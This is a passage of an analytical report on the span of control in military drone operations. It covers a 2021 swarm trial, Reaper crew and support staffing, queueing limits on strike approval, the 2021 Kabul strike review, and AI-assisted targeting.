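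The 16.2% is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. The average score during the demonstration was 54.9, with a standard deviation of 5.0. Assuming a normal distribution, about half of the true values would be in overload if every score were 5 points too low, and only about 2% if every score were 5 points too high. Errors of this size are plausible because one of the five components is a constant borrowed from another task and another responds to stress. The estimates are more useful for showing when the work became harder than how close the commander was to a limit.

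### The people around the commander

Only the commander gave orders to the robots, but a colleague specified the plans and tactics to issue, for example by asking for a search of a particular building. The colleague therefore handled part of what Cummings and colleagues call the outermost loop, mission management. But both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload. One found it especially demanding when a colleague switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

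Both commanders had been on the team since October 2017 and had helped develop the system. They used the interface for 3 to 8 hours a week. Their experience helped them work around faults, and on 17 November commander B repaired a display problem during the shift. One commander said that placing a waypoint for a robot required some understanding of how the route planner worked. A newly trained soldier would probably have had more trouble handling faults and placing waypoints.

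Other team members had these jobs:

- setting out the robots before each shift and starting them up
- setting up the dispatcher and checking its connection to the network
- watching for danger as safety spotters in the field
- walking through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive neutralised aircraft
- changing the batteries

The researcher who collected the workload data also passed messages between the commander and the rest of the team.

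Neither Adams and colleagues nor Brown and Adams give the size of the whole team, so their papers can't be used to calculate a reliable number of robots per person. The battery changes give some idea of the labour involved. On 16 November at least 64 aircraft had flown by the end of the demonstration, and the first full change of batteries took roughly five minutes. If the crew had to service 64 aircraft in that time, at 30 seconds each, it would have needed six or seven people. The 30 seconds is an assumption, but one or two people could hardly have kept up.

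With 74 robots and a hypothetical mission crew of 15, the ratio would be about five robots per person. That is far better than one operator per drone, but far short of one operator for all 74.

### When the network failed

The robots communicated through a private mobile-phone network and needed a clear line of sight to its base station. Buildings and trees regularly blocked the signal, and sometimes the whole network failed. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart the dispatcher and every robot.

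On 17 November this happened repeatedly. For the first hour and a half the team managed to fly only two physical aircraft, as a test. It then launched a larger group in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, and aircraft of the oldest model began falling out of the sky almost immediately. The display was not receiving position data, so the commander had to fix the connection before ordering the remaining aircraft of that model to return. Yet about 94% of the workload estimates for this shift were in the normal range. Similarly, commander A had no overload on the afternoon of 18 November, when many robots failed to launch and the network broke down again. A commander may have little to do because nothing is flying, so a low workload score doesn't mean that the swarm is working.

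Delays could be harder to deal with than complete failures. Commander A described a period when position data arrived at least half a minute late, saying, "We were flying blind." The team kept assigning tasks even though neither the display nor the dispatcher had the robots' current positions.

Automatic assignment also caused problems when commanders could not trust the dispatcher to choose the right robots. On one shift it would have assigned physical and virtual aircraft alike, although safety spotters were standing near the physical ones. Commander A had to select virtual aircraft individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger the spotters, and described feeling "red lined" in such situations. Both commanders said that choosing robots one by one was much more work than letting the dispatcher do it. In effect, they were directing single robots again instead of a swarm, and lost most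 of the advantage in numbers.

Adams and colleagues don't attribute any of these failures to jamming. Better equipment could prevent some of them. The Northrop Grumman team used a mesh network, in which robots pass on each other's messages. Taranta and colleagues point out that with a single base station, two neighbouring robots can't communicate unless both are connected to it, which increases the risk of collisions. A mesh can keep nearby robots in contact, although the commander still needs a connection to it.

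### From the trial to a fielded unit

Adams and colleagues conclude that a single person can supervise 100 robots. They argue that overload was brief and that the algorithm's workload estimates rose and fell with the commander's activity, even though the algorithm had been trained on a different task. On average, the commanders also rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did. Conditions were hard, with days at the site averaging 13.5 hours and the commander's room often colder than the air outside. In Oregon State University's *Drones and swarm robotics*, Adams says no objective measurements had previously shown a person keeping a normal workload with so many robots in a city. She told Robertson the result was a first step and not "a final solution".

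This case is persuasive for several dozen physical robots on a reconnaissance mission. Even if the workload scores are badly wrong, the commander on 16 November did launch 74 robots, deal with blockages and send many of them out again. That is strong evidence that human attention alone does not limit an operator to one drone. It also suggests that commanding this many robots requires them to handle routine problems themselves, and requires software that chooses robots for each task reliably enough that the commander rarely has to.

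The evidence is much weaker for missions in which someone has to interpret what the drones see. Software can look up a printed code's single meaning in a table, but a camera filming a real street produces uncertain identifications and false alarms. Adams and colleagues expect that these, or even a few live video feeds, could raise the commander's workload. An operator who has to check a picture before each decision could spend most of the available time on a handful of drones, even if the others fly well.

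The trial also didn't compare one commander with two, or a large swarm with a small one, on the same mission, so it doesn't show how many robots are worth giving to one person. Some of the 74 may have added little, especially those that enemy codes neutralised soon after launch.

The people running the programme did not expect armies to adopt the full ratio immediately. In *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021), programme manager Timothy Chung says that one soldier may be able to operate "a handful of robots" in the near term. The next planned step was to train a soldier to take over from the engineer and assess whether the system was ready.

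In the same article, John Watson, the head of training at Fort Campbell, estimated that searching the mock town on foot would take more than a company of soldiers, and that one soldier could do it with a fully developed swarm. The estimate of one soldier doesn't include the people who launch, repair and recharge the robots. But a company usually has at least 100 soldiers, so even with a support crew of 30, searching with the swarm would take less than a third as many people.

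## Support staff and round-the-clock shifts

Support staff far outnumber aircrew in US Reaper units. CSIS puts a typical combat line at 108 people, of whom 26 are pilots or sensor operators. Most of the others work on the ground, and the total is high partly because someone has to be on duty at every hour. Support work and round-the-clock shifts help explain why drone units are so large, but it is less clear that either affects how many drones one operator controls.

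### Who works on a Reaper flight

The flight begins at a base within reach of the target area, where maintainers service the aircraft and load its weapons. A local launch crew controls the takeoff over a direct radio link. According to Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's drone squadrons, this crew then switches on the aircraft's satellite terminal and has the aircraft climb before handing control to the crew in the United States. Communications technicians maintain the ground antennas and make sure the satellite link works during the handover.

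The local crew is needed mainly because of signal delay. CSIS calculates that a signal takes 0.54 seconds to travel from a ground station to the aircraft and back through a high-orbit satellite, which is too long for landing by hand. One local pilot and one sensor operator also stand by throughout the mission in case the aircraft has to return early or a replacement has to take off. At least two pilots and two sensor operators are therefore always on duty for one aircraft on station.

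Other specialists plan the mission, forecast the weather and pass on intelligence. Air Force Reserve Command counts more than 30 Air Force career fields that support each patrol.

CSIS places 49 of the 108 people in mission control, including 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators. The other 59 launch and recover the line's four aircraft, and only 3 pilots and 3 sensor operators are among them. More than half of the 108 are maintainers. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) gives a slightly higher count and divides it by role:

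| Role | Mission control | Launch and recovery | Intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10 | 4 | |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 4 | |
| Mission coordinators | 10 | | |
| Maintenance | 8 | 55 | 14 |
| Leadership | 16 | | 23 |
| Video analysis | | | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | | | 12 |
| Weapons and tactics | | | 16 |
| Total | 54 | 63 | 95 |
| CSIS total | 49 | 59 | left out |

The two counts differ mainly because the Guardian's total of 212 includes 95 people who process what the drone collects. For mission control and launch, the counts are close, at 117 and 108 people.

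Much of the disagreement between published totals probably comes from whether they count analysts. For example, if the figure of about 170 people per patrol covers the same non-analyst staff as the CSIS count, about 62 of those people could be analysts. The cost data that CSIS uses also leave out analysts. Norton's 2016 study for the Pentagon, *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, leaves out both analysts and maintainers.

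CSIS reasonably leaves analysts out because it is comparing drones with crewed aircraft, and the same camera flown for the same hours produces the same amount of video with or without a pilot on board. But analysts belong in a calculation of what multi-drone control would save, because if one operator controls four drones, there are still four video feeds to watch.

### What a wider span saves

The headcount of one combat line can be written as

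headcount = F + C / k

Here k is the span of control, C is the number of aircrew the line needs when each crew controls one aircraft, and F is the number of people it needs regardless of the span. With a span of two, one crew covers two lines, so each line needs half as many aircrew.

In the CSIS figures, C is the 20 pilots and sensor operators in mission control, and F is the other 88 people. The launch crews belong in F because they deal with each aircraft only around take-off and landing, however many a mission crew controls in between. This gives:

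- k = 1: 88 + 20 = 108 people
- k = 2: 88 + 10 = 98 people
- k = 4: 88 + 5 = 93 people

The first doubling of the number of aircraft per crew saves ten people per line, the second saves five, and a third would save two or three. Even if one crew could control every Reaper in the Air Force, each line would still need about 88 people.

The result depends on who counts as aircrew. If a pilot can supervise several aircraft on automatic routes but each camera still needs its own sensor operator, C is only 10. If wider spans also reduce the launch crews, which is the most generous assumption, C is 26. The table shows these cases and the Guardian's count, which includes analysts.

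| Staff who become fewer as the span grows | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | Saved at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission pilots only (10) | 108 | 103 | 100.5 | 7% |
| Mission pilots and sensor operators (20) | 108 | 98 | 93 | 14% |
| All aircrew, including launch crews (26) | 108 | 95 | 88.5 | 18% |
| Mission pilots and sensor operators (20), with analysts in the total | 212 | 202 | 197 | 7% |

The formula simplifies by treating F as fixed for each line. An active-duty squadron usually flies five lines, according to Norton, so some of its leaders and technicians presumably serve several lines already. Sharing them more widely would also reduce staffing, but a squadron could do that without changing the span of control.

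Several other changes would save as many people as multi-drone control. CSIS notes, for example, that point-and-click controls could let one person do the work of both pilot and sensor operator. That would remove ten people per line, as many as a span of two would, without requiring anyone to control a second aircraft.

The launch crews may be cut first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Training Program Gives One MQ-9 Maintainer the Skills of Three* describes upgrades that let the Reaper take off and land automatically and let maintainers connect it to the satellite network before take-off. The crew in the United States can then control the aircraft from the start of the flight, so the overseas base needs no pilots or sensor operators. By CSIS's count, this removes six people, one more than widening the span from two drones to four.

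The same article describes a course at Holloman Air Force Base that teaches maintainers in electronics, weapons and general aircraft servicing to do each other's jobs. A maintainer who can do all three doesn't have to wait for a colleague. The base has already sent out smaller teams as a result, though the article doesn't give the size of the reduction. If such training reduced the 55 maintainers at the launch site by a fifth, it would save 11 people, slightly more than doubling the span would save.

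An air force might also use a wider span to fly more aircraft rather than employ fewer people. The United States seems likely to do this, because CSIS found that commanders immediately used up any extra drone capacity they received. With a span of four, the 20 aircrew for one line could cover four lines. But the number of maintainers, coordinators and other staff needed would rise from 88 to as many as 352, so the Air Force would have to find up to 264 more.

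The need for support staff limits the benefit of having each pilot control more aircraft, but it doesn't limit how many aircraft a pilot can handle. The 2021 field trial also needed a ground crew, and its commander still launched 74 robots.

### Filling a seat for 168 hours a week

A week has 168 hours. Someone with a 40-hour job might spend 32 of them on duty after leave, illness and training. Keeping one seat filled at all hours therefore takes

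168 / 32 = 5.25 people

The shift factor is the number of people needed to keep one position staffed around the clock. It applies to any continuous job, such as answering an emergency phone line. Keeping both a pilot's seat and a sensor operator's seat filled takes 10.5 people in total.

The Air Force's goal of ten crews per Reaper line requires almost twice as many, and the launch crews come on top of that. For the larger Global Hawk, Norton gives a ratio of 15 crews. Dividing 168 hours by the number of crews shows how long each person would spend at the controls in an average week:

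| Crews per line | Hours at the controls per person per week | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 32 | The calculation above |
| 8 | 21 | Slightly above actual Reaper and Predator staffing in early 2015 |
| 8.5 | 20 | Emergency level in early 2015 |
| 10 | 17 | Reaper goal |
| 15 | 11 | Global Hawk |

The figure of seventeen hours a week is low partly because, as Norton explains, the ratio also has to cover leave, days off, administrative duties and professional education. CSIS adds limits on flying time and rest requirements. The assumption of 32 productive hours a week suits someone whose only job is to staff one seat. Military pilots have other duties, so the resulting figure of 5.25 is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what a squadron needs.

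Part-time staff raise the factor further, to almost 19 people per seat in a typical reserve squadron. For each crew position, such a squadron has 56 people, 41 of them part-timers, to cover three lines.

The two figures for early 2015 come from an internal memo by General Herbert Carlisle, then head of Air Combat Command. The news report that quotes the memo, *Air force drone fleet breaking point pilot shortage*, is a weak source because it is on what looks like a copy of another outlet's site. But its account of a shortage fits other evidence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Carlisle told a Senate subcommittee that the drone pilot career field was only about 83% staffed and that at least a quarter of pilots should be in training at any time instead of constantly in combat.

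Lieutenant General Robert Otto, the Air Force's intelligence chief, wanted to cut patrols from 65 to 60 for a year or two. Otto said crews were working six-day weeks and had been "surging for essentially seven straight years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If a force had eight crews per patrol, cutting from 65 patrols to 60 would raise that to about 8.7, just above the emergency level in the memo.

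Hiring more people did not quickly close the gap. These are the active-duty figures for Predator and Reaper crews in GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020):

| Group | Authorized | Assigned | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 260 (22%) |
| Pilots, September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 332 (20%) |
| Sensor operators, September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 358 (28%) |

The number of pilots rose 45% in four years, but the number of authorized positions rose almost as fast. One reason was a January 2017 policy that gives units separate periods for combat and training, so crews no longer have to do both at once. To carry out the policy, the Air Force planned to add a wing by 2024.

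The total number of pilot positions is also much larger than the crew ratio suggests. In 2015 the Air Force flew 60 lines, which require 780 pilots at 13 per line, including the launch crews. If the number of lines was about the same in 2019, more than half of the 1,652 authorized positions were for something else, such as instructing, staff work or periods away from combat. A pilot needs about a year of training before the first combat mission, and trainees don't count as assigned.

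The shortage seems to have ended since then. In May 2024, Air Force officials told GAO that they had enough drone crews because so many people were staying in the job. This is the most recent official statement, but it gives no numbers, and how many crews are enough depends on how many lines the Air Force wants to fly. The officials also said they now had enough instructors because the number of crews needing training had changed.

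### Why shifts make drones look inefficient

A seat staffed around the clock needs several operators, whatever the one on duty is doing. Suppose the operator on duty always controls four drones. The unit has to employ 5.25 operators to keep that seat filled, so it has only 0.76 drones per operator employed, even though each operator controls four during a shift.

Official comparisons can mix up these quantities. *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (Pawlyk, 2018) reports a claim by Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, then head of Air Force training, that it takes about ten people to operate one drone at any given time, compared with roughly 1.5 people per aircraft in crewed aviation. Ten is the number of crews per line, including those asleep or on leave. It is also close to the number of people on duty in mission control if all 49 work in shifts, since 49 / 5.25 is about 9. The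 1.5 can hardly include the mechanics of a crewed aircraft, so the comparison probably makes drones look worse than they are.

Drones need more aircrew per flight because they can fly for longer than one crew can work. A crewed aircraft has to land when its crew reaches the limit of a working day. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant Colonel Rob Perrin, a navigator who was retraining as a Predator pilot, pointed out that a drone can stay up while a fresh crew takes over. CSIS found that the Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours per aircraft a year, compared with 400 to 800 for most crewed surveillance aircraft. Personnel costs per Reaper were similar to those for an F-22 fighter, but drones had considerably lower personnel costs per flying hour than crewed surveillance aircraft.

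Round-the-clock shifts are therefore a good explanation for why a unit that watches a road for months needs more people than an experiment that lasts a few hours. They don't explain why a pilot on duty controls only one Reaper.

If anything, a shortage of crews should increase the span. The Ukrainian unit whose pilots each handle up to five bombers adopted this method to save manpower, according to Mukhina. The US Air Force had a similar incentive, since it was short of 332 pilots and 358 sensor operators in September 2019. A span of two would have freed five pilots and five sensor operators per line, or about 300 of each across 60 lines, which would have covered most of the shortage.

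CSIS calls operators the most expensive part of the workforce and the part that limits growth. Saving ten operators may therefore be worth more than saving ten people whom the Air Force can recruit easily, which is the best reason not to dismiss multi-drone control for saving only 9% of a line's staff.

The Air Force kept one crew per aircraft even after a single pilot had flown four Predators at once. Staffing needs can't explain that choice. They may have indirectly delayed a change, since crews who were already missing routine training had little time to learn a new way of flying. But that would explain a delay of a few years better than a rule that lasted through both growth and shortage.

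### Cheap drones still need people

The Reaper may be a poor guide to modern drones because it is an expensive aircraft that has to come back, so it needs mechanics and a runway. War on the Rocks notes that units also have to retrieve, refuel and maintain recoverable naval drones, often every few hours or days for small ones. An FPV (first-person-view) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera picture, often flies into its target, so nobody has to recover or repair it. *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Air Force, after losing aircraft in the war with Iran, wants a cheaper and more expendable successor to the Reaper sooner than planned.

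The formula supports part of this reply, because a wider span saves a larger share of the people when F is small. A hypothetical team with one pilot and one helper for each drone would go from 2 people per drone to 1.25 if each pilot controlled four drones, a saving of 38%. If each drone instead needed three people besides the pilot, the same change would save only 19%. Both savings are larger than for a Reaper line, so support staff are an even weaker reason for controlling one cheap drone at a time.

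But the drones that most need multi-drone control are often reusable. Andrii Chulyk, who heads the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, told Mukhina's source that 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance. The company's software flies a small quadcopter to an observation point and brings it back after 30 to 40 minutes of work. Someone then has to change the battery. Someone also has to reload heavy bomber drones when they return.

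Disposable drones save on repairs, but someone has to keep building new ones. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) cites a press report that soldering a single FPV drone takes up to 45 minutes. A pilot interviewed for the paper in Kyiv in 2024 said one unit needed hundreds of drones a week. At 300 drones a week, the soldering alone would take up to 225 hours, which is a week's work for about seven people at 32 productive hours each.

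Few of the people who support a drone unit appear in its headcount. Volunteers and small workshops build many of the drones, and the usual price of about $500 leaves out their labour. A senior Ukrainian commander estimated that 80% of the people involved in the war are civilians. The estimate is one person's impression and covers far more than drones, but it suggests how much work a count of soldiers would miss. An army without such volunteers would have to pay for this work, although factories could probably do it with fewer people.

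Some support has to stay with the unit. Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching the humans in the loop*, report that the schools of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps train drone engineers and electronic warfare specialists as well as pilots. Protecting crews can also take people. A volunteer pilot told Matlack and colleagues that units in difficult sectors have to keep FPV drones in the air to guard reconnaissance crews against Russian drones. A reconnaissance flight may then need a second drone and perhaps a second pilot, even if the reconnaissance drone flies itself.

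The ground crew can also limit how many small drones are in the air. Mukhina reports that a bomber may need over 25 minutes to reach its target and as long to return. Suppose a flight lasts 50 minutes and the ground crew takes 10 minutes to fit a new battery and load the bombs. By the fan-out formula, one crew can then keep (50 + 10) / 10 = 6 bombers in use, with five in the air at any time. If the work takes 25 minutes, the crew can keep only three in use, with two in the air.

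If a unit had only enough ground crew to keep two bombers in the air, a pilot who could handle five would have only two to control. This is the only case in which support staffing limits how many drones each pilot controls. The unit must either add ground crew or fly fewer drones. A shortage of ground crew also doesn't explain why a unit with several drones in the air at once gives each one its own pilot.

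Automating the ground work may not reduce the number of people needed. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade, warned against autonomy for its own sake and said that automated launch from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people. Lesin gave no figures. As a hypothetical example, a unit with six interceptor drones and one pilot for each would need only two pilots if new equipment let each pilot handle three drones. If the launch robots needed three technicians, the unit would still save one person, but if they needed five, it would employ one more person than before.

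## Authorizing each strike

An armed drone that finds a target usually has to wait for someone to approve the attack. If several drones find targets at about the same time, the last one may run low on battery, or its target may leave, before anyone approves its attack. Commanders might therefore see little point in giving one operator several armed drones. Experiments often leave this delay out. In the strike simulation described earlier, for example, the aircraft started with their targets already assigned.

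### From detection to weapon release

US forces treat targets they know about in advance differently from those that turn up during a mission. For planned targets, staff do most of the work in the three or four days before the flight. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, approves the missions. Authority to attack then normally passes to the crews, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

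A target that turns up during a mission goes through a sequence the military calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Approval comes in the "target" step. The table shows the main tasks according to Air Force doctrine and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

| Task | Who usually does it | What can be delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and locate the target | Sensor operators and intelligence analysts | The drone's own crew can do it if they found the target |
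| Estimate harm to civilians | Targeting staff at the air operations center | Specialists outside the war zone can do it |
| Give legal advice | A military lawyer | The lawyer only advises, and the commander decides |
| Approve the strike | The joint force commander or the air commander | Either can pass this down to a senior officer in the operations center, or to aircrew with set criteria |
| Release the weapon | The crew of the chosen aircraft | The operations center can choose a different aircraft |
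| Assess the damage | Surveillance crews first, analysts later | Specialists outside the war zone can do the later analysis |

Specialists far from the fighting can do a large share of this work. In the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Air Force's targeting center provided about three-quarters of the civilian harm estimates and almost all the damage assessments, according to Major General Margaret Woodward, who led the US air forces there.

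If a strike's expected harm to civilians exceeds a set level, the decision to authorize it goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also rule out basing the decision on a casualty estimate alone, so software that calculates the estimate faster would not remove the need for a person's judgement.

Neither doctrine gives a typical time for the whole process. The U.S. Air Force says that the "target" step can take longest because it has so many requirements, but that the whole process must finish within minutes for some targets. Staff can save time by working on several steps at once. An armed drone that finds its own target can also complete every step without help from another aircraft and with a much shorter approval.

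Small drone units in Ukraine generally have a shorter approval chain. Near the front, the crew of a reconnaissance drone often finds a vehicle, an officer watching the video chooses it as a target, and a pilot flies an FPV drone into it. The warhead is small and few civilians remain nearby, so estimating the harm to them often takes little time. Little public information is available about who may approve which targets, and practice probably varies between brigades.

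### How approvals form a queue

Suppose N drones find targets at the same moment and one person needs d minutes to decide on each strike. The first drone doesn't wait, the second waits d minutes, and the last waits (N - 1) × d minutes. If a drone can wait at most L minutes before its decision begins, then

(N - 1) × d ≤ L

N ≤ L / d + 1

For example, if each decision takes 3 minutes and a drone can wait at most 12 minutes, the limit is 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 drones. A sixth would have to wait 15 minutes. This calculation applies only if each drone has enough battery left after a 12-minute wait for its own decision and the attack. If the 12 minutes also have to cover the decision, the limit falls to four.

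The target's movement, as well as the drone's battery, can set the maximum wait, L. A Reaper can circle for hours, but if a car may drive into a crowded street after 2 minutes, L is 2 minutes. One person who needs 3 minutes per decision can then approve only one of these strikes in time.

Several changes would raise the limit of five:

| Change to the example | Most drones |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
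| Drones find targets 1 minute apart | 7 |
| Drones find targets 2 minutes apart | 13 |
| Drones find targets 3 minutes apart or more | No limit from the queue |
| Two people approve strikes | 10 |
| The commander approves an area in advance, and each strike needs a 30-second check | 25 |

When arrivals are staggered, each drone lengthens the queue by only the decision time minus the gap between arrivals. If s is that gap, the limit is L / (d - s) + 1. But real targets appear at irregular intervals. If they appear at random, once every 4 minutes on average, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 4.5 minutes, even though the approver is idle a quarter of the time.

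A second approver doubles the number of drones but also the number of approvers, so there are still only five drones for each.

Approving an area in advance helps most because the slow part of the decision then happens before take-off. US doctrine already allows this. Planners can set up "kill boxes", areas in which aircraft may attack with little further coordination, and commanders can give crews criteria for releasing weapons. A civilian may enter the area after the commander has approved it, so advance approval suits a trench line better than a town.

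### Whose time the approval takes

In US practice, the person who approves a strike is often not the pilot. If ten drones find targets at the same time and one person must approve every strike, the wait is the same whether the drones have ten pilots or two.

Waiting for approval to strike reduces how many drones a pilot can control only if the pilot has to look after the drone during the wait. Pilots often do, because the crew has to keep the target in view. If they lose it, they may have to find and identify it again.

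The effect depends on how often drones find targets. Suppose each target occupies the pilot for 20 minutes, from detection to the first damage assessment. If a drone searches for 5 hours before finding each target, the fan-out formula gives (300 + 20) / 20 = 16 drones per pilot. If it searches for only 20 minutes, the formula gives two. A pilot watching quiet roads could therefore control many more drones than a pilot in heavy fighting, even under the same approval rules.

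The US Air Force has tried an arrangement that takes advantage of this. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, then the Air Force's military deputy for acquisition, described a console in Nevada from which one pilot could handle four Predators, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Sensor operators could do simple work, such as monitoring a site, and the pilot would take over if the mission called for a strike. This works well unless two of the aircraft need to attack at the same time, in which case one has to wait or get another pilot.

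### The Kabul strike

Assigning more people to each armed drone, so that someone has time to check every target, may not be enough to prevent mistaken strikes. A US strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows why. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and US forces expected another attack.

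General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that as many as six Reapers had watched a compound that morning (U.S. Central Command, 2021). US forces believed that the militant group ISIS-K was using the compound. The forces followed a white Toyota Corolla from there for about eight hours because intelligence reports had repeatedly mentioned such a car. In the 36 hours before the strike, the people in charge had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some contradictory, about possible attacks.

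The car's driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. He backed into a courtyard about 3 kilometres from the airport at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit the car at 4:53. The strike cell, the team directing the operation, had reported only two adult men there.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the U.S. Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official review, 22 of them directly involved. *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (U.S. Air Force, 2021) blames execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, the people watching saw someone hand over a computer bag and remembered that the airport bomber had used one. Said found no violation of the law.

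Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* adds that the strike cell was in Qatar, and that the support teams operating the aircraft could give the cell more context only through a secure chat. Said also found that careful study of the video showed evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch.

At least 22 people were therefore involved in a decision about one car. They had plenty of time to watch the car but very little to check the courtyard. According to McKenzie, the car had not stopped there earlier that day. Giving them fewer drones to control would not have lengthened the last minutes before the strike. More observers might have noticed the child, but only if they doubted what everyone else believed and could get the others to listen. According to Said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accountability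 for Erroneous Kabul Strike Up to Combatant Commands*, many people were involved in the breakdown and no particular individual caused it.

Said recommended taking steps to counter confirmation bias, sharing information better, and reviewing how crews check for civilians. None of these requires one operator per drone. Sharing information might be easier with fewer people, since each additional team has to pass on what it sees.

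People disagree about how far the case applies to other strikes. McKenzie described it as self-defence under extreme time pressure and said that planned strikes on ISIS-K would allow much longer observation. Said warned against generalising from the strike, which he called "very unique", but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that it raises doubts about the methods of the whole drone programme. The strike shows that a large crew can share the same mistake, but not how often such errors happen.

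### Checking targets suggested by AI

Software can shorten the work that comes before a decision. The main US example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and process targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. Journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 after it did.

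The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a total of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a person spent 3 minutes on each, the decisions would take 17 hours a day, which a single seat staffed around the clock could cover. At 5,000 targets a day, they would take 250 hours, so ten or eleven people would have to be deciding at any moment. For planned strikes, no aircraft has to circle while someone decides.

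But three minutes may not be enough for a careful decision. Manson warns that the ability to cross-check targets is declining as the process speeds up, although the military says commanders always make the final call. The Arms Control Association reports that critics blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran. The total number of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, so it can't settle this dispute.

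Air Force experiments have measured planning time more precisely than approval time. In the DASH-2 exercise, human staff produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about 8 seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as people and reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

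That is about 300 solutions per problem. A person who looked at each for 10 seconds would need 50 minutes. In practice, the software would have to pick out a few, and the person would depend on its choice. With faster planning, the approver must therefore either check more solutions or know less about the alternatives.

Laboratory studies examine the decision more directly, but the experimenters choose the time limit. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), participants had about 2.5 seconds to judge each object in a simulated drone view. An AI assistant marked each object as a target or non-target, either instantly with 78% accuracy or after a short delay with 90% accuracy. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets and members of the public had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst.

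Putting 10 seconds into the queue formula with a 12-minute maximum wait gives a limit of 73 drones. That limit would be far too high for real strikes, because the participants only had to recognise an object, without estimating harm to civilians, consulting a lawyer or deciding whether the attack was worth the risk.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports how often people correctly identified objects on a simulated radar screen, and how often they raised false alarms, when given 6, 9, 12 or 15 tasks. The researchers used the results to set rules for which decisions the software should refer to a person. The same method could set how many strike decisions each approver handles, if the tasks included the slower checks involved in approving a strike.

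An older experiment shows that workload matters even when the decision itself is quick. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell counted how often participants in a four-aircraft simulation destroyed a target after a message had cancelled the attack. This happened seven times in the busier sessions and once in the quieter ones. The busier sessions had somewhat more cancelled targets, nominally three per person instead of two, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

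People whose software fired unless they objected and people with the manual version both made more of these errors than people with the two middle versions of the display, but the differences were not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell still suggest that firing by default may be unacceptable for weapons, while a high level of automation may suit reconnaissance. If so, an operator could supervise more drones during a search than during an attack.

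### Where approval is quick or unnecessary

If strike approval were the main limit, operators of unarmed reconnaissance drones should control clearly more aircraft than operators of armed ones. The few comparable figures cover crewing, not the number of aircraft per operator, but they don't suggest that unarmed drones need fewer people. In 2007 the unarmed Shadow needed as large a crew as the armed Predator, and the unarmed Global Hawk has a higher crew ratio than the armed Reaper.

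This test is weaker than it looks, because unarmed drones often find targets for artillery or other drones. Their operators may also have to keep the camera on a target while someone else decides whether to attack. Flights that have nothing to do with a strike would be a better comparison. Ukraine's cargo drone flights come close, and one operator does supervise several of those drones. But the pilot with five bombers also supervises several drones, and those missions end in an attack. That pilot's unit may avoid a queue for approval by choosing fixed targets before take-off, although public accounts don't describe how it approves them.

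Experiments without weapons also suggest spans well above one. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people on a simulated search-and-rescue mission thought they could manage 6.83 drones on average, or 7.54 with an AI adviser, though these figures are opinions rather than measured limits. The strike simulation gave each participant four armed aircraft, so weapons alone don't limit an operator to one.

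Air Force planners have treated flying drones and approving strikes as separate problems. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on drone capabilities, wanted one pilot to oversee a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones while a human still decided on airstrikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Under this plan, the need for human approval would limit how many drones could attack at once, but the others could keep searching.

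The need to approve each strike explains less well why pilots in Ukrainian FPV units control so few drones. Their approval chain is short, yet each pilot usually flies only one drone, because steering it by hand would rule out flying a second even if approval were instant.

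## Jamming and lost links

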